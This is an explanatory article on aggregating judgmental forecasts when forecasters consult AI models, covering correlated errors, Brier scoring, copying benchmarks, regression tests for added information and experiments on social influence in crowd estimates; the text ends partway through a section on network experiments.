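# How to Collect Forecasts So That People Who Consult AI Still Add Independent Information

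## Accuracy, shared error and independent information

Judgmental forecasting means asking people for the probability of a future event and later checking their answers against what happened. Governments, companies and research institutes use it for elections, wars and epidemics, and increasingly for the progress and risks of artificial intelligence. Organisers usually ask dozens of people the same question and combine their answers into a single forecast, called the aggregate, because a group's average tends to be more accurate than its typical member. For example, users of Metaculus, an online platform founded in 2015, submit probabilities, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent ones.

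Many people who give forecasts now ask an AI model first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. This is sensible, since Wilson found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the best forecasting bots are now about as accurate as professionals. But fifty people who consult the same model give fewer than fifty independent opinions, so each person's forecast can become more accurate while the aggregate becomes less accurate.

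In a recent case, a crowd and a model were both wrong about when the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would be proved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and near 2035 just before the announcement. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Over the summer, top human and AI forecasters had both given a 5% chance that AI would solve any Millennium Problem, one of a short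 list of prize problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, during 2026 (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

Anyone who had checked the crowd against the model would have found that they agreed, and might well have taken this as confirmation. One event proves little, and many of the Metaculus forecasts were stale. Mowshowitz assumes that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035. There is also no evidence in this case that the forecasters took their view from a model; they may just have read the same things that the models learned from. The cause hardly matters to a person looking at both numbers, because two forecasts that fail together are worth little more than one.

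### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 80% was right, so accuracy has to be measured over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

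Part of that score is luck. Suppose that the available evidence supports a probability q and the forecaster reports p. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is the square of the forecaster's error, which is zero only if the forecaster reports exactly q.

Near 0 and 1, squared differences between probabilities are small even when the evidence differs greatly. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.05% has a squared error of 0.999 and a forecast of 0.5% has a squared error of 0.990, although the second probability is ten times the first. The two forecasts are much further apart in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, 1.4 at 80%, −5.3 at 0.5% and −7.6 at 0.05%.

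On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose a question starts at 50%, and two analysts with separate pieces of evidence each arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their evidence together supports odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both had instead read the same report, the right answer would still be 80%. Both forecasts and their average are 80% in either case, so whoever combines them has to know how much of the evidence is shared information, which several forecasters have, and how much is independent information, which appears in neither the model forecast nor anyone else's. Pushing an average away from 50% to allow for separate evidence is called extremizing.

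### Why averaging stops helping

Averaging forecasts improves accuracy only to the extent that the forecasters' errors differ. If one forecaster is ten points too high and another is ten points too low, their average is exact, but if both are ten points too high, the average is also ten points too high.

Let each of n forecasts have an error with variance s², which is the mean squared error when the forecasts have no consistent lean in one direction. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average then contains n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) cross terms of size rs², all divided by n²:

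variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If n forecasters' errors each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. When r is 0, this is s²/n, which approaches zero as the crowd grows. When r is positive, the variance never falls below rs², however many people join. The equivalent number of independent forecasters, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), is the number of people with uncorrelated errors whose average would be just as precise. For positive r, it cannot exceed 1/r. Fifty people are equivalent to about 8.5 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.1, about 3.2 at 0.3 and about 1.3 at 0.77. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten people are equivalent to 2.7 independent forecasters, and the next forty together add less than half of one.

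In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated these limits for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low". The value of each additional source can drop quickly, and even an endless supply of dependent sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), published in the same journal, explains their result.

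*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), on combining the answers of language models, defines the diversity that matters as weakly correlated errors, rather than spread among the estimates. If one forecaster's estimate is always ten points higher than another's, their estimates differ but their errors are perfectly correlated. Accuracy also matters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of models on 113 Metaculus questions and found that the strong teams had members that were accurate and had weakly correlated errors. Wilson's contest also suggests that accuracy matters, since a team of the ten best bots matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question lower than the professionals.

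Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, asking all three is worth about 1.2 independent models. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the most that any number of models with this correlation could be worth. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier work.

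That comparison may well exaggerate the gap. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and everyone who forecasts a question shares its outcome. If two strangers answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects luck that all forecasters share, and the human figures are comparable only if they include it too. The three models are also old, and they answered from each question's title and background text, so they all lacked the same news. An organiser would do better to measure the correlation on their own questions than to rely on 0.77.

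### Fifty people and one model

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of consulting a model. Fifty people make blind forecasts, meaning that they forecast before seeing anyone else's estimate. Their forecasts have an error variance of 1 on the log-odds scale, so a typical error is the distance from 50% to 73%. A model's forecast of the same question has an error variance of 0.25, so its typical error is the distance from 50% to 62%. The model's errors are unrelated to the people's.

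Each person now sees the model forecast and moves towards it. Their weight on advice, w, is the share of the distance they move. The error of the revised forecast is (1 − w) times the person's own error plus w times the model's, so its variance is (1 − w)² + 0.25w². This is smallest at w = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Consulting the model at that weight removes four fifths of the individual's error variance, so it is the right advice for a single forecaster.

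Averaging the fifty revised forecasts still shrinks what remains of the personal errors, but it leaves the error of 0.16 unchanged because that error is the same in all fifty.

| Error variance | Human errors independent | Human errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One blind forecast | 1 | 1 |
| One revised forecast | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The model forecast alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of fifty blind forecasts | 0.020 | 0.314 |
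| Average of fifty revised forecasts | 0.161 | 0.173 |
| Blind average and model forecast, combined with the best weights | 0.019 | 0.139 |

If the human errors are independent, consulting the model makes the crowd's error variance eight times as large. If they correlate at 0.3, the crowd's error variance is already high without the model, and consulting it nearly halves that variance. Consultation starts to help at a correlation of about 0.15, which is within the range that Spiro cites for people. No general argument can therefore show whether consultation helps or harms a crowd, and people who have seen opposite effects may both be right.

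The bottom row performs best in both columns because an organiser who collects blind forecasts and keeps the model forecast separate can choose the model's weight afterwards. An average of revised forecasts also combines the crowd and the model, but it fixes the model's weight at 0.8, which suits an individual. The best weights are inversely proportional to each source's variance. The model's weight is then only 0.07 when human errors are independent, and 0.56 when they correlate at 0.3.

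This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the organiser knows the variances. An organiser who doesn't know them could give the people and the model equal weight. This produces a variance of 0.141 when human errors correlate at 0.3, which is almost as good as the best mixture. When human errors are independent, it produces 0.068, which is worse than ignoring the model but still well below 0.161. Equal weighting becomes a serious problem when one source is much more accurate than the other. In an invented example with a model variance of 0.05 and the correlated crowd, equal weighting gives a variance of 0.091, which is worse than using the model alone. The right weights would still gain a little from the people, lowering the variance from 0.05 to 0.043. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, where combining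 the best human evaluator with the best model did worse than that model alone under several standard combination rules.

The second assumption, that the model's errors are unrelated to the people's, is more doubtful because models learn from what people write. Across five topics, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average errors and those of the Metaculus crowd before ChatGPT. The figure is fragile with so few topics, but a positive correlation is unsurprising. Suppose that each person's error has a correlation of 0.3 with the model's error and with every other person's. The best individual weight on advice then rises to about 0.89, and the average of the revised forecasts has a variance of 0.232, compared with 0.212 when the sources are kept separate. Keeping them separate is still more accurate, but the difference in variance falls from 0.033 to 0.020.

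Experiments give the arithmetic some support. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with combining independent human and AI judgments, and found that the independent combination was more accurate. In the paper's model of how people take advice, however, when the AI is more accurate than the humans, people who accept its advice freely can outperform the independent combination, even if they are bad at telling good advice from bad.

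It is harder to establish whether real crowds have already shifted towards the models. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, no clear influence remained. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when few forecasters are likely to have had much practice with ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about 2026.

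### Best for whom

Forecasters who want to be accurate individually should rely on the model more than is best for the accuracy of their average. Each should give the model a weight of 0.8. If human errors were independent, an organiser who had to set one weight for everybody would get the most accurate average with 0.07. Each forecaster's error variance would then be 0.86 instead of 0.20, so people whose pay or rank depends on their individual scores would have a strong incentive to ignore a request to use the lower weight.

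Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, showed that the mean of analysts' earnings forecasts puts too much weight on what the analysts all know and too little on what each knows privately. This can happen even when every analyst weights the two correctly for their own forecast, because averaging cancels the noise in the private information but not the noise in the common information. The same mechanism explains the finding in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* that shared information limits a crowd's accuracy by correlating its errors. An AI model that everyone consults is also a source of common information, and an unusually persuasive one.

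People who read the aggregate also need to know how far to trust it. In the example with independent human errors, the fifty revised forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.2 in log-odds, so if their average is 50%, most of them fall between 45% and 55%. A reader who assumed they were independent would expect their average to be off by about 0.03, but it is typically off by 0.4, about fourteen times as much. The blind forecasts vary much more, with a standard deviation of 1, but their average is typically off by only about 0.14, which is what their spread would suggest.

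Prices can mislead their readers in a similar way. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models investors who combine a forecast from public data with a private clue. A better public forecast leaves less for the clue to explain, so investors trade less on the clue, and its effect on the price becomes harder to distinguish from random buying and selling. The investors' forecasts improve, but the price carries less new private information. This result comes from theory and simulation, and it holds when the private clues concern the same underlying quantity that drives the payoff.

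An organiser who knows the model's forecast and the weight of 0.8 can in principle recover the blind forecast from the revised one by subtracting 0.8 times the model's forecast and dividing the remainder by 0.2. But the division also multiplies any rounding or careless error by five, and people rarely know how much weight they gave to advice, or keep a record of which model they asked and what it answered. Writing down the blind forecast before consulting the model takes a minute and makes this calculation unnecessary.

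This matters most to a reader who already has the model forecast, as nearly anyone now can, and who wants the crowd to supply information the model lacks. In the example, adding the blind average to the model forecast would reduce the error variance from 0.25 to 0.019 if human errors are independent, or to 0.139 if they are correlated. A reader who instead receives the revised average, and gives equal weight to it and the model forecast because they seem to be separate opinions, ends up with a weight of 0.9 on the model and an error variance of about 0.20, which one forecaster with the same model could have achieved alone.

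## Measuring what forecasters add to a model's forecast

An organiser who already has a model forecast should judge people by how much they improve on it, and should decide how to measure the improvement before anyone forecasts. Accuracy alone is a poor measure because someone who copies an excellent model gets an excellent Brier score without adding anything, and someone with a mediocre score may know a fact that the model lacks. To tell the two apart, the organiser has to record the person's forecast, the outcome, and the model forecast as it stood at the time. The same model, asked six months later, may give a different answer or have access to the outcome.

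### How good the models are now

The better the model, the less room people have to improve on it. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks this with ForecastBench, a benchmark that puts the same kinds of questions to AI systems and to superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in earlier tournaments. Half the questions are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket and often concern one-off events.

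The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. But the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it compares people and models on different questions. It adjusts statistically for difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results from it by early December.

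Metaculus avoids this problem by giving bots and people the same questions at the same time. It also hides the forecasts of its professionals, the Pros, so that the bots cannot copy them. According to Metaculus, the combined forecast of ten leading bots scored 1.25 points per question below that of ten Pros on the 99 questions in the spring comparison, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20.03 points behind. On this scale, a team gains about one point by giving 1% more probability to what happens, for example 50.5% instead of 50%.

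In the summer comparison, Wilson found that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nine of the ten individual Pros outscored every bot in spring, but only four of the ten did in summer. In August, de Neufville counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, makes two fair objections to the institute's claim of parity. The first is that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. The second is that anyone could use a database to answer some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

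The company's evidence that people are still ahead is weaker. It cites its own client work, which it calls a small sample, and forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, but only eight decisions are scheduled a year. It also cites the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared. Its most useful objection is that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting or just restating market prices. The institute itself had reported a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

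### The copying benchmark

To check whether a person improves on a model's forecast, the organiser can compare the person's Brier score with a copying benchmark, the score the person would have received for submitting exactly the forecast he or she was shown. The organiser calculates both scores on the questions the person answered and subtracts the person's score from the benchmark. Suppose a model gives 60% and a person who has seen this answers 70%. If the event happens, the person's squared error is 0.09 and the copier's is 0.16, a gain of 0.07. If it does not, the errors are 0.49 and 0.36, a loss of 0.13. A positive average over many questions means the person did better than copying.

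In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) applied this to 423,396 forecasts of market questions on ForecastBench, where entrants see a market price for each question. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

The 442 entries lost to a more recent market price than the one the entrants were shown, although the post describes the two as the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* confirms that ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score. As Dominus explains further down, the code takes that score from the price on the day the forecasts were due, and the price in the question set was ten days older. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and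 the older one 0.084.

Dominus also makes a fairer comparison, between the entries on ForecastBench's public leaderboard and a forecaster who simply copies the older price. ForecastBench publishes its scores on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Copying the older price would have earned 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries, about three quarters, scored no higher than that. This is a plain count with no significance test. The institute runs its own baseline models both with and without the price, and they typically scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Seeing the price greatly improved their forecasts, but copying it unchanged would typically have scored higher still.

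The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both beat the copier. They were also the only two entries that came close to beating the newer price. Their separate p-values were 0.017 and 0.004. The institute and Good Judgment had already singled them out in public. The p-values would mean little if Dominus had instead picked the two out of 527 after seeing the results. An organiser gets the same protection by naming in advance the people or groups to be tested.

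The superforecasters had seen the prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their forecasts are therefore revised forecasts, so ForecastBench cannot show how much they would have known without the market.

A person can beat the copying benchmark without having new evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%. A fixed formula that pushed the system's forecasts away from 50% improved its Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Someone who made the same adjustment to every model forecast, without reading the questions, would beat the copying benchmark but add nothing, because the organiser could apply the formula in a spreadsheet.

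A forecaster who loses to the copier may still add information. A doctor forecasting an epidemic, for example, may be badly calibrated and still know which hospitals are filling up. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) points out that subtracting the copier's score from everyone's does not change their ranking on a common set of questions, because the same number is subtracted from each score. The benchmark shows who beats the copier, but an organiser who wants to know what people add needs another calculation.

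### Testing for added information

A regression can estimate how much weight the person's forecast deserves once the model forecast is known. The organiser converts both forecasts to log-odds and uses the resolved questions to fit

log-odds of the event = a + b × (model's log-odds) + c × (person's log-odds).

The constant a corrects for a general lean towards yes or no, and b corrects for a model that hedges or exaggerates. If the person knows only what the model knows, c should be about zero, however accurate the person is. Suppose instead that the person and the model have independent evidence, both are well calibrated, and each question has a 50% probability before either sees any evidence. Then b and c should both be 1, because independent evidence adds up in log-odds. A person who mechanically exaggerates the model's forecast gets no credit, because b already makes that correction.

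The calculation takes four steps:

1. Move forecasts of 0% and 100% slightly inwards, since their log-odds are infinite.
2. Fit the equation with the model forecast alone.
3. Add the person's forecast and see how much better the equation predicts the outcomes.
4. Repeat the comparison on questions left out of the fitting, because an extra variable always improves the fit to the questions that produced it.

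The size of c is easy to misread if people saw the model's forecast before answering. If a forecaster and a model have separate evidence, b and c are both 1 for a blind forecast. If the forecaster instead sees the model's forecast first and answers with a weight on advice of 0.8, b becomes −3 for the model and c becomes 5 for the person. These values only undo the forecaster's move towards the model, so they don't show that the person has become five times as informative or that the model has become harmful.

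The improvement in fit is a steadier measure than c. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, written by a group that develops forecasting systems, uses it to compare what models and people add to a market price on ForecastBench. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats (the unit of a logarithmic score with natural logarithms) per forecast, which raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about 9% on average. Models from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026 added about 0.001 nats, or 0.1%, and newer models added no more than older ones.

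The figure for people comes from a single round with 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. Most of the models came from the benchmark's standard set and worked from fixed prompts. Systems that outside teams had equipped with research tools did modestly better. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a current system with good search adds. It does show that the test can detect human information, even among people who had seen the price.

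The same paper warns against using the test to rank individuals. It reports that rankings of forecasters by c, estimated separately on two random halves of the questions, had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. An organiser can use the regression to decide whether a group adds something, but should not base individuals' pay on it.

### When a simple average helps

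Even if people have something to add, averaging their forecast with the model's may not be the way to get it. For two forecasts f and g of an event with outcome y, ordinary algebra gives

((f + g)/2 − y)² = ½(f − y)² + ½(g − y)² − ¼(f − g)².

Across a set of questions, the Brier score of the simple average of two forecasts equals the mean of their Brier scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between the forecasts. This is an identity, so it holds for any forecasts and outcomes, whether or not the forecasts are independent or calibrated.

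Suppose the model scores 0.10 and the people score 0.12. The mean of the two scores is 0.11, so the average of the two forecasts beats the model only if a quarter of the mean squared disagreement exceeds 0.01. This requires a typical disagreement (the square root of the mean squared disagreement) of more than 20 percentage points. If the two sources are equally accurate, any disagreement makes the average better than either, so Pros who tie with bots can still improve the forecast.

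The less weight the weaker source gets, the less it has to disagree with the better source for the combination to beat the better source alone. If the weaker source gets weight w, the combination wins when the mean squared disagreement times (1 − w) exceeds the difference between the two Brier scores. If the model scores 0.10 and the people score 0.12, giving the people some small weight helps as long as the typical disagreement exceeds 14 points. An organiser can measure disagreement before any question resolves. If people and model are typically three points apart, their average will score only about 0.0002 better than the mean of their scores, whatever the outcomes.

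When one forecast is much less accurate than another, averaging the two is unlikely to beat the better one. In one comparison in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, the average of several models had roughly twice the Brier score of a prediction market. If the scores were 0.16 and 0.08, for example, a simple average of the two forecasts would beat the market only if they typically differed by more than 40 percentage points. The paper also explains why other researchers had found that models matched human crowds. Those crowds were panels of generalists who each answered once, whereas market traders keep reacting to news and to one another. Whether a model's forecast adds to a human one therefore depends heavily on how the organiser collected the human one.

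Alur and colleagues found that a weaker source did help. They tested their system on 322 questions from a prediction market, at five dates each. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, but weighting the market two thirds and the system one third scored 0.106 on questions not used to fit the weights. These figures imply that the market and the system typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points, so a plain average would have scored about 0.107 and also beaten the market.

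The researchers ran this test on events that had already happened, so the search results may have revealed the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, casts doubt on claims of parity with superforecasters that rest on such tests. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained a leak, and found that even pessimistic corrections for leaks changed the score on ForecastBench by less than 1%.

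On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the same system scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 when it could see the price. The market scored 0.097, and mixing it with the 0.075 forecast gave 0.079, worse than the system alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price carries no additional signal there, but the system's forecast most likely already included the price's information, so adding the price again didn't help. An organiser who tests what people add to a model after they have consulted it can make the same mistake, and dismiss a source because its information has already been used.

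People added nothing to the best model's forecast in the tournament described in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. Evaluators ranked 30 new ventures by how much money they expected each to raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, and the best human's had a correlation of 0.45. Combining the two rankings lowered the model's correlation to 0.67.

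Equal weights explain part of the loss, but better weights would hardly have improved on the model alone. In a linear combination, a person improves on the model only if the person's correlation with the outcomes exceeds the model's correlation with the outcomes multiplied by the correlation between person and model. The paper puts the correlations between its experts and the top models at roughly 0.2 to 0.58. If this pair were at the top of that range, equal weighting would produce a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, and the threshold would be 0.58 × 0.74, or 0.43, which the expert's 0.45 barely exceeds. If the pair's correlation were 0.2, even equal weighting would produce about 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the model alone.

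The two results are compatible. Traders in a market can act on anything they know, while everyone in the venture tournament worked from the same project information. The human evaluators had little chance to know anything the model didn't, so they could add to its forecast only by interpreting the same material better, and they interpreted it worse. The evidence is also thin, because the tournament covered only 30 ventures. Even the difference between 0.74 and 0.45 had a p-value of 0.063.

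*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes generally that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. For example, the older *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17 to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but that averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

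### How alike the sources are

Correlated errors are not a reliable sign of redundancy, because part of Spiro's correlation of 0.77 comes from luck that the three models shared. If that luck has variance L and each forecaster's own mistakes have variance v, then the correlation between forecasters' errors is L/(L + v) even when their mistakes are unrelated.

Spiro's figures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16, and the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If the crowd's score were entirely due to luck, models with unrelated mistakes would show a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors. The observed 0.77 would then mean a correlation of about 0.5 between the mistakes themselves. The crowd must have made some mistakes, so the real value probably lies between 0.5 and 0.77. That is still a lot of overlap,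 but much less than Spiro suggests by describing the three models as a single oracle with noise.

The averaging identity supports this reading. The outcome cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other, so the disagreement between two models can be calculated from their errors. Spiro's scores, biases and correlations imply that any two of the models typically disagreed by 25 to 29 points. Claude Sonnet scored 0.161 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.182, and their simple average would have scored about 0.150, better than either alone. Combining the two would therefore have given a useful gain even though their errors had a correlation of 0.74.

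The formula also implies that errors become more correlated as forecasters improve. As v shrinks towards zero, L/(L + v) approaches 1, so two perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* summarises a related finding by Jeddi and colleagues (2026), that models correlate more with the human consensus as they get better, and so add less when combined with it. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since two sources that both approach the truth also approach each other. It would be worrying if the models were moving towards the consensus on questions where the consensus is wrong, but we can't tell from a rising correlation alone which of these is happening.

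### How many resolved questions the tests need

Most exercises have too few resolved questions to show whether forecasters add anything to the model's forecast. Let d be the true average gain per question and s the standard deviation of the gain across questions. A test at the usual 5% level needs about (2.8 × s/d)² independent questions to detect the gain four times out of five.

The interval Dominus reports for the superforecasters implies an s of about 0.065 for their 0.017 lead over the market price. The spring comparison on Metaculus implies an s of about 18 points. For the regression, the corresponding rule is about 3.9 divided by the gain in nats. These assumptions give the following numbers.

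| True effect | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| Brier score 0.017 better than copying | about 110 |
| Brier score 0.010 better than copying | about 330 |
| Brier score 0.005 better than copying | about 1,300 |
| People add 0.09 nats | about 45 |
| People add 0.01 nats | about 390 |
| People add 0.001 nats | about 3,900 |
| Bots and Pros differ by 1.25 points | about 1,650 |

A tournament with 50 resolved questions can therefore detect a contribution as large as the superforecasters seem to have made in 2024, but would usually miss one a third that size. Step 4 of the regression matters most in small samples. With 50 questions, adding an uninformative forecaster improves the fit by about 0.01 nats on average, ten times what the models truly added on ForecastBench. Spiro's test for AI influence on Metaculus forecasts used 179 questions but would have needed about 500.

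Adding more forecasters does not make up for a lack of questions, because they all forecast the same outcomes. Repeating forecasts of the same question doesn't help either, so the 1,610 forecasts in Alur and colleagues' market test cover closer to 322 independent outcomes. Related questions can have the same problem. For example, the answers to ten questions about infection rates in ten countries may all depend on whether one new variant spreads.

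Questions that are nearly settled also add little, because there is hardly anything left to know. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. An organiser with room for only a hundred questions should favour those on which the model is unsure, and vary the subjects so that the forecasts will not all turn out right or wrong together.

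## Showing forecasters other people's estimates

Psychologists have run experiments to measure how people's estimates change when they see other people's. Participants answer a question alone, see the answers others gave in the same round, and then answer again. A control group answers the same number of times without seeing anyone else's answers, because some people improve just by thinking again. Most of these experiments ask for quantities the researcher can check, such as the number of sweets in a jar, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of future events. But they let researchers measure separately how seeing other people's answers affects individual errors, the spread of the answers and the error of the aggregate, which don't always change together.

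### The Zurich experiment

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on showing people each other's estimates. It involved 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. Each student answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, the students saw the group's mean on two questions, all twelve estimates on another two, and no one else's estimates on the last two. They earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so they gained nothing by agreeing with each other unless it made them more accurate.

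Exposure greatly reduced the spread of the estimates but did not significantly reduce the error of their geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of a few enormous estimates. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so a reader who wanted to bracket it had to include about one more estimate on each side than in the control condition. The students also became more certain of their answers. Anyone who consulted such a group would have heard twelve similar and fairly confident opinions, and might have trusted them more than scattered opinions that were just as accurate.

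Lorenz and colleagues report in a footnote that the collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean, and their significance tests partly support this fall. Yet other researchers often cite the experiment as if the error had risen. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, write that the collective deviation from the truth increased, although Schweitzer was also an author of the original paper. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, write that the students "converged to worse answers".

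The fall was partly accidental. A few huge guesses pulled the ordinary mean of the first estimates far above the truth. On the murder question, the mean was 838 and the true figure was 198. The geometric mean was 174 on that question and too low on all six. Students who moved towards the displayed mean therefore moved up, which happened to be the right direction.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' individual estimates had improved. This follows from the results that Lorenz and colleagues had already published. For any set of estimates,

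average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of the estimates.

This extends the previous section's identity for two forecasts to any number of them. If the error of the mean stays the same while the variance falls, the individuals' average error must fall by as much as the variance does. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) accept this and explain it with the same identity. They still worry about an outside decision-maker who consults a team of experts and finds varied opinions and high confidence. Opinions tend to stay varied even after people have influenced each other, so the decision-maker may assume that the truth lies somewhere in the middle of the range when it is near the edge.

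That worry is reasonable, but "undermine" is a strong word, because the aggregate stayed about as accurate as before. Seeing other people's estimates made the group's spread a worse guide to its error, but the experiment doesn't show that an organiser who took the geometric mean would have got a less accurate estimate.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found clearer gains for individuals. They put undergraduates in groups of eight to ten, showed them each other's estimates and confidence, and gave them 90 seconds per question to discuss their reasons in an online chat. Individual errors fell significantly on 12 of 16 questions, whether the researchers paid people for their own accuracy or for the group's. People who answered twice without a chat did not improve on any question. The spread of estimates also fell on most questions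 in the chat groups.

Gürçay and colleagues then applied their own statistical tests to the Zurich data and found a benefit there too. They conclude that discussion improved the aggregate, but their main tests compare the errors of individuals. Those tests support Farrell's point and do not show whether the aggregate improved.

They also found no consistent rise in confidence, which may not conflict with the Zurich result because the two studies measured confidence differently. The Zurich students rated how certain they were, while the chat participants estimated how many members of their group would do worse than them. Everyone in a group can become more certain of their answers without expecting to outperform more of the others.

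### Who sees whom

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people recruited online. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in full. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They answered three times. Before the second and third answers, people in a network saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to.

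The researchers compared two kinds of network, each with 40 members. In the 13 decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In the 13 centralised ones, one randomly chosen person, the hub, had many more connections than anyone else, so the hub's estimate affected what most members saw. Participants did not know the shape of their network. Another 320 people, in eight groups, answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimates.

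| Change between first and third answers | No exposure | Decentralised | Centralised, hub pulls towards truth | Centralised, hub pulls away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation) | −3% | −43% | −42% for all centralised networks | −42% for all centralised networks |
| Error of the group's mean | no significant change | −10% | −43% | +19% |
| Error of the group's median | no significant change | −12% | −48% | +32% |

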